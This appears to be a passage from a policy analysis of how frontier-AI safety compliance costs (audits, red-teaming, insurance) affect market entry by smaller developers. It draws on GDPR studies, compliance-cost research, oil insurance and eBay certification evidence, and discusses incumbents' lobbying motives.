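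If B raised 13.15% less than the $620 million it needs, it would be short by about $82 million, or about 17 times the middle estimate of its yearly assurance costs. This is only an illustration, since an average across many deals doesn't predict what one firm can raise. The comparison also exaggerates the loss if investors moved money from Europe to America, because the move would lower European investment and raise the American investment it is measured against. Still, the illustration suggests that legislators could help B cheaply by making its duties easy to predict. Part of the problem with the GDPR was that young firms couldn't tell which practices complied.

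*The Short-Run Effects of the General Data Protection Regulation*, an earlier paper by three of the same researchers, found that the law had much weaker effects between its enactment in 2016 and its start in 2018 than after it took effect. Steady investment in AI before the Illinois audits begin in 2028 would therefore be poor evidence that the audits are harmless.

Customers can also react in ways that favor incumbents. For *Privacy & market concentration* (2022), Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg repeatedly recorded which outside technology vendors more than 27,000 websites used in 2018. One week after the GDPR took effect, the websites were using 15% fewer vendors. They were more likely to keep the biggest ones, so concentration among vendors rose by 17%, mostly because Google and Facebook gained share. A hospital choosing an AI supplier might likewise pick A because it thinks A is more likely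 to have its paperwork in order.

Most of this effect disappeared by the end of 2018, so a study that covered only the first week would have overstated the damage. Advertising vendors still remained 6.3% more concentrated than before the law. But the recovery may only show that websites stopped worrying about enforcement, since regulators didn't fine them over these practices until the end of 2020. The study also measured vendors' shares of website connections, not whether customers paid more.

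### Costs by size of firm

The studies above each cover one law. Trebbi, Zhang and Simkovic (2023), in *The Cost of Regulatory Compliance in the United States*, tried to measure the cost of complying with all regulation. They rated 19,636 job tasks by how closely each relates to regulation, then combined the ratings with pay data from a survey of about 1.2 million American workplaces for 2002 to 2014. The average firm spent between 1.34% and 3.33% of its wage bill on compliance, depending on how broadly they defined compliance.

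Firms with about 500 employees bore the heaviest burden. The share of wages they spent on compliance was 47% larger than the smallest firms' share and 18% larger than the largest firms', so the largest firms' share was about 25% larger than the smallest firms'. Trebbi and colleagues find two main causes: many laws exempt small firms, and large firms can give the work to full-time specialists, who do it more cheaply. They find no evidence that inspectors treat small and large firms differently in ways that would explain the pattern.

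These data are a reason not to treat every duty as a fixed cost. Dividing fixed costs by revenue makes B's burden more than 90 times A's, but the differences in these data are below 50%. The cost of complying with regulations often grows with the business, as it does when a company opens more restaurants and each needs food inspections. The American frontier laws also exempt firms like B from most of the work. A developer that has just passed $500 million in revenue may be like the 500-employee firm, too large for the exemption but too small to spread the cost.

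The study leaves out the cost of setting up compliance for the first time, which every new firm has to pay, and the cost of work bought from outsiders. Both matter a great deal for AI. In surveys, outside advisers account for only 2.8% of compliance costs in finance and 8.7% in manufacturing, so leaving out outside work may not matter much in those industries. But about half of B's middle total goes to outside red-teamers, auditors and insurers. B's burden could therefore be much heavier than the economy-wide pattern suggests, and the ninetyfold figure is still the better guide to the items it covers.

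### Compulsory cover and certificates

A 2001 Texas law required oil and gas firms to buy private insurance for damages beyond their own assets, according to a summary by the American Economic Association. Insurers based premiums partly on each firm's safety record and ability to pay for environmental damage. *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (Boomhower 2019) used state records to compare firms' behavior and found that small firms produced less and did considerably less environmental harm after the law. Larger firms with better environmental records took over most of the lost production. Some expensive production stopped, but its cost to society may have exceeded its benefits.

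The law would probably count as a success if judged on pollution as well as the number of small producers, because some small firms had been profitable only while other people bore the risk. Judged on the number of small producers alone, it would count as a barrier to entry. A mandate could affect B in the same way. But oil customers lost little when production moved to large firms, because the oil was the same, whereas B's customers might lose a model that nobody else offers if B left the market. Insurers also had far more experience with oil wells than they have with frontier AI, so AI premiums would be less likely to match the true risk.

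Certification can help newcomers more than incumbents. *Market Structure, Reputation, and the Value of Quality Certification* examines the "top rated seller" badge on eBay. The badge helped sellers more if they had a short track record, if few rivals had the badge, or if the market was crowded. AI customers may likewise learn more from a favorable audit of B, which they may barely know, than from one of A, which they have relied on for years. At a 40% profit margin, B would recover the $700,000 cost of its audit from $1.75 million of extra sales, less than 2% of its revenue.

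The comparison favors voluntary audits. An audit is worth most to a seller when few others have one, so a legally required audit for everyone would do less to set B apart. Extra assurance also doesn't always impress the people it is meant for. When GAO asked credit-rating agencies about companies that bought the Sarbanes-Oxley audit voluntarily, representatives of two said it would raise their confidence, and another said it might not change a rating.

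The right standard also depends on the market. *Raising the Bar* (Hui, Saeedi and colleagues, 2023) studied what happened when eBay made its certificate harder to earn. According to the American Economic Association, consumers gained mostly in markets with more complaints, where quality may have mattered more to them. Hui says a lower standard might work better in other markets, such as Uber, where passengers just need a ride. By that reasoning, a frontier model that could help with a cyberattack should get a strict audit, while C's invoice reader needs only a simple check. The strict audit would cost C up to 48% of its revenue and give its customers little benefit.

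### New developers near the frontier

Safety rules for frontier AI are too recent for studies like these. The EU's requirements began to apply in August 2025, and the most expensive American requirement, the Illinois audit, is more than a year away. The claims on both sides are therefore predictions. Writing for the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, Appenzeller and Perault (2025) argue in *To Help AI Startups Compete, Use Revenue-based Thresholds* that steep compliance costs on model development will make the market more concentrated, but they give no measurements of those costs.

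One of their own figures weakens the argument as it applies to firms like B. They estimate that up to 90% of the true cost of developing a model comes before the final training run. At 90%, B's middle assurance total would be 0.3% of its development cost.

Several young companies have nevertheless built models at or not far behind the frontier.

| Developer | Founded | Country | Releases open models |
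|---|---|---|---|
| Z.ai | 2019 | China | Yes |
| MiniMax | 2021 | China | Yes |
| DeepSeek | 2023 | China | Yes |
| Moonshot AI | 2023 | China | Yes |
| Mistral | 2023 | France | Yes |
| xAI | 2023 | United States | Yes, some older ones |

Established companies have entered too, including Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models, and Meta, which made Llama.

All six young firms started at least 18 months before the European duties applied. Their entry shows that a new company could find enough money, chips and staff, but not that it could afford the new duties, because the firms decided to enter before they had to pay for compliance.

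The duties might not have applied to some of these firms anyway. DeepSeek reported that its V3 model, released in December 2024, was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, or pieces of text, and used 37 billion parameters to process each one. Training takes roughly six operations per active parameter per token, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations in total. That is about a third of the EU's threshold and a thirtieth of the American one. A new firm that trains this efficiently can enter without facing most of the duties priced in the earlier sections.

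Since 2023, China has required many generative AI services to undergo a security assessment before the public can use them. The assessment largely covers political content and other unlawful material, so its cost is a poor guide to the cost of a safety case. But several firms were still willing to enter a market that required official clearance, at least when investors expected the market to be large.

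Open models also make entry much cheaper for firms like C. Appenzeller and Perault describe a DeepSeek model built by training Meta's Llama on examples produced by a larger DeepSeek model. They estimate that this final training step probably cost under $1,000, although the research behind the examples very likely cost millions. C's cheapest comparison with an existing safety case would cost $27,500, more than 27 times as much as that step. As building a model gets cheaper, safety checks become the larger part of these firms' entry costs, even if the checks themselves don't get more expensive.

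### Why so few firms enter

The table lists six newcomers, which is few for a market this large. The need for compute and capital, assurance costs, or a shortage of customers and talent could explain this. All three explanations could be true at once, but they lead to different predictions.

| Explanation | What it predicts | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Compute and capital | More entry when chips get cheaper or investors more generous, whatever the safety rules | Well-funded firms with enough chips still decline to enter |
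| Assurance costs | Less entry where duties begin, and firms that stay just below a threshold or avoid the EU | Covered and exempt firms enter at the same rate after duties begin |
| Customers and talent | Firms with good models but few sales, or with money but no experienced staff | New firms quickly win large customers and hire from the leaders |

The main evidence that compute and capital are bigger barriers to entry than compliance is the difference in spending. Leading developers spend billions of dollars a year on computing, while even A's high assurance total is only $87 million. But the Chinese firms' progress, despite American export controls that have limited their access to the best chips, suggests that a follower needs less computing than a leader. If so, capital is a lower barrier to getting near the frontier than to reaching it first.

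Mistral seems to have struggled to find customers. Trout put its annualized revenue at only about $30 million in mid-2025, about two years after it was founded. By then Mistral had trained capable models and raised money. The European duties hadn't begun, so the assurance costs of the new laws can't explain the low revenue. Customers may have preferred better models from larger companies, or products they already used. Google, Meta and Alibaba can offer a new model to their existing users the day it is released, whereas B has to find its users one contract at a time.

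The effect of talent on entry is harder to assess. Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI, and a shortage of people with that experience would limit how many new firms can start. If talent were the main limit, new firms should appear mostly when senior researchers leave the leading laboratories, and investors should compete to fund them before they have a product. DeepSeek is a partial counterexample because it grew out of a Chinese hedge fund.

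A better test would compare covered and exempt models before and after a duty begins. Let *T*₀ and *T*₁ be the number of new models above the threshold before and after, and *U*₀ and *U*₁ the number just below it. The estimated effect is

(*T*₁ − *T*₀) − (*U*₁ − *U*₀)

Suppose developers release eight models above the EU threshold and ten just below it in the year before enforcement, and six above and twelve below in the year after. The formula gives a loss of four models. But the total is 18 in both years, so perhaps two developers trained slightly smaller models and nobody left the market. The comparison counts each move twice, as it does when venture capital moves from Europe to America.

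The number of frontier models released each year is also very small. If the average is eight and releases are independent, six or fewer will appear by chance in 31% of years, and four or fewer in 10%. The app study could detect a 47% fall because it had millions of apps. An equally large fall in frontier models might look like an ordinary bad year, so a finding of "no significant effect" would be very weak evidence that there was no effect.

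Asking investors and founders would probably reveal more than counting models. The German survey asked whether developers had finished an app and then decided not to launch it. A competition official could ask AI firms whether they had abandoned a funded project and, if so, what they were quoted for computing and for assurance, and which customers had turned them down. The quotes would be better evidence than the founders' opinions, because founders have a reason to blame regulation. Officials could also compare where firms release their models. If a firm launches a model in America but withholds it from Europe, capital and talent can't explain the difference, although privacy or copyright rules might, rather than safety rules.

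### Whether incumbents gain from the rules

OpenAI and Anthropic supported California's 2026 legislation on AI auditors, which makes critics suspicious. A company can profit from a rule that raises its own costs if the rule hurts its competitors more, which economists call "raising rivals' costs."

Incumbents do have a financial motive to accept assurance costs that could drive out a rival. In the earlier example of a four-firm market, each firm earns $4.8 billion a year before fixed costs. If one left, each of the other three would earn $7.5 billion, a gain of $2.7 billion a year. That gain is about 31 times A's high assurance total, so accepting that total would be profitable if it raised the chance of a rival's exit by just over 3 percentage points.

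But a motive doesn't show that the rule has that effect. California's legislation doesn't require any developer to hire an auditor, so its main effect on prices would come from the registration duties it places on auditors. If these raised auditors' fees by 10%, B's middle audit would cost $50,000 more, or 0.05% of its revenue, and A would pay $250,000 more for five audits. A firm with $1 billion in assets seems unlikely to give up over an extra $50,000.

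The strongest reply to the critics is that the American frontier laws exempt small firms from the expensive duties and impose those duties on the companies that support the laws. The laws therefore raise incumbents' costs and leave their smaller rivals' costs nearly unchanged.

But the reply is incomplete. A medium-sized competitor that has just passed $500 million in revenue has no exemption, and the extra duties take a far larger share of its revenue than of A's. The largest developers already do much of what the laws require, so a legal duty may add little to their costs. B may also feel pressure to copy them, because courts judge negligence partly by industry practice, and customers may start asking for the audit that California's law makes optional. Legislators can also remove an exemption later, once the duties are familiar.

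Opponents of the rules have commercial interests too. Appenzeller and Perault suggest that legislators consider very high thresholds, and they mention a Texas proposal set at $100 billion in revenue. They say this threshold would probably still separate start-ups from larger providers. But Anthropic and OpenAI both have annual revenue far below $100 billion, so it would exempt the two best-known frontier developers along with the start-ups that Andreessen Horowitz invests in.

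Support for a bill is therefore weak evidence about what the bill does. Companies' positions on amendments may reveal more. An incumbent that opposes an exemption for small firms may want to burden its rivals, or it may sincerely believe that their models are as dangerous as its own. It would have a harder time giving a safety reason for opposing free government testing for small firms, since their models would then be checked.
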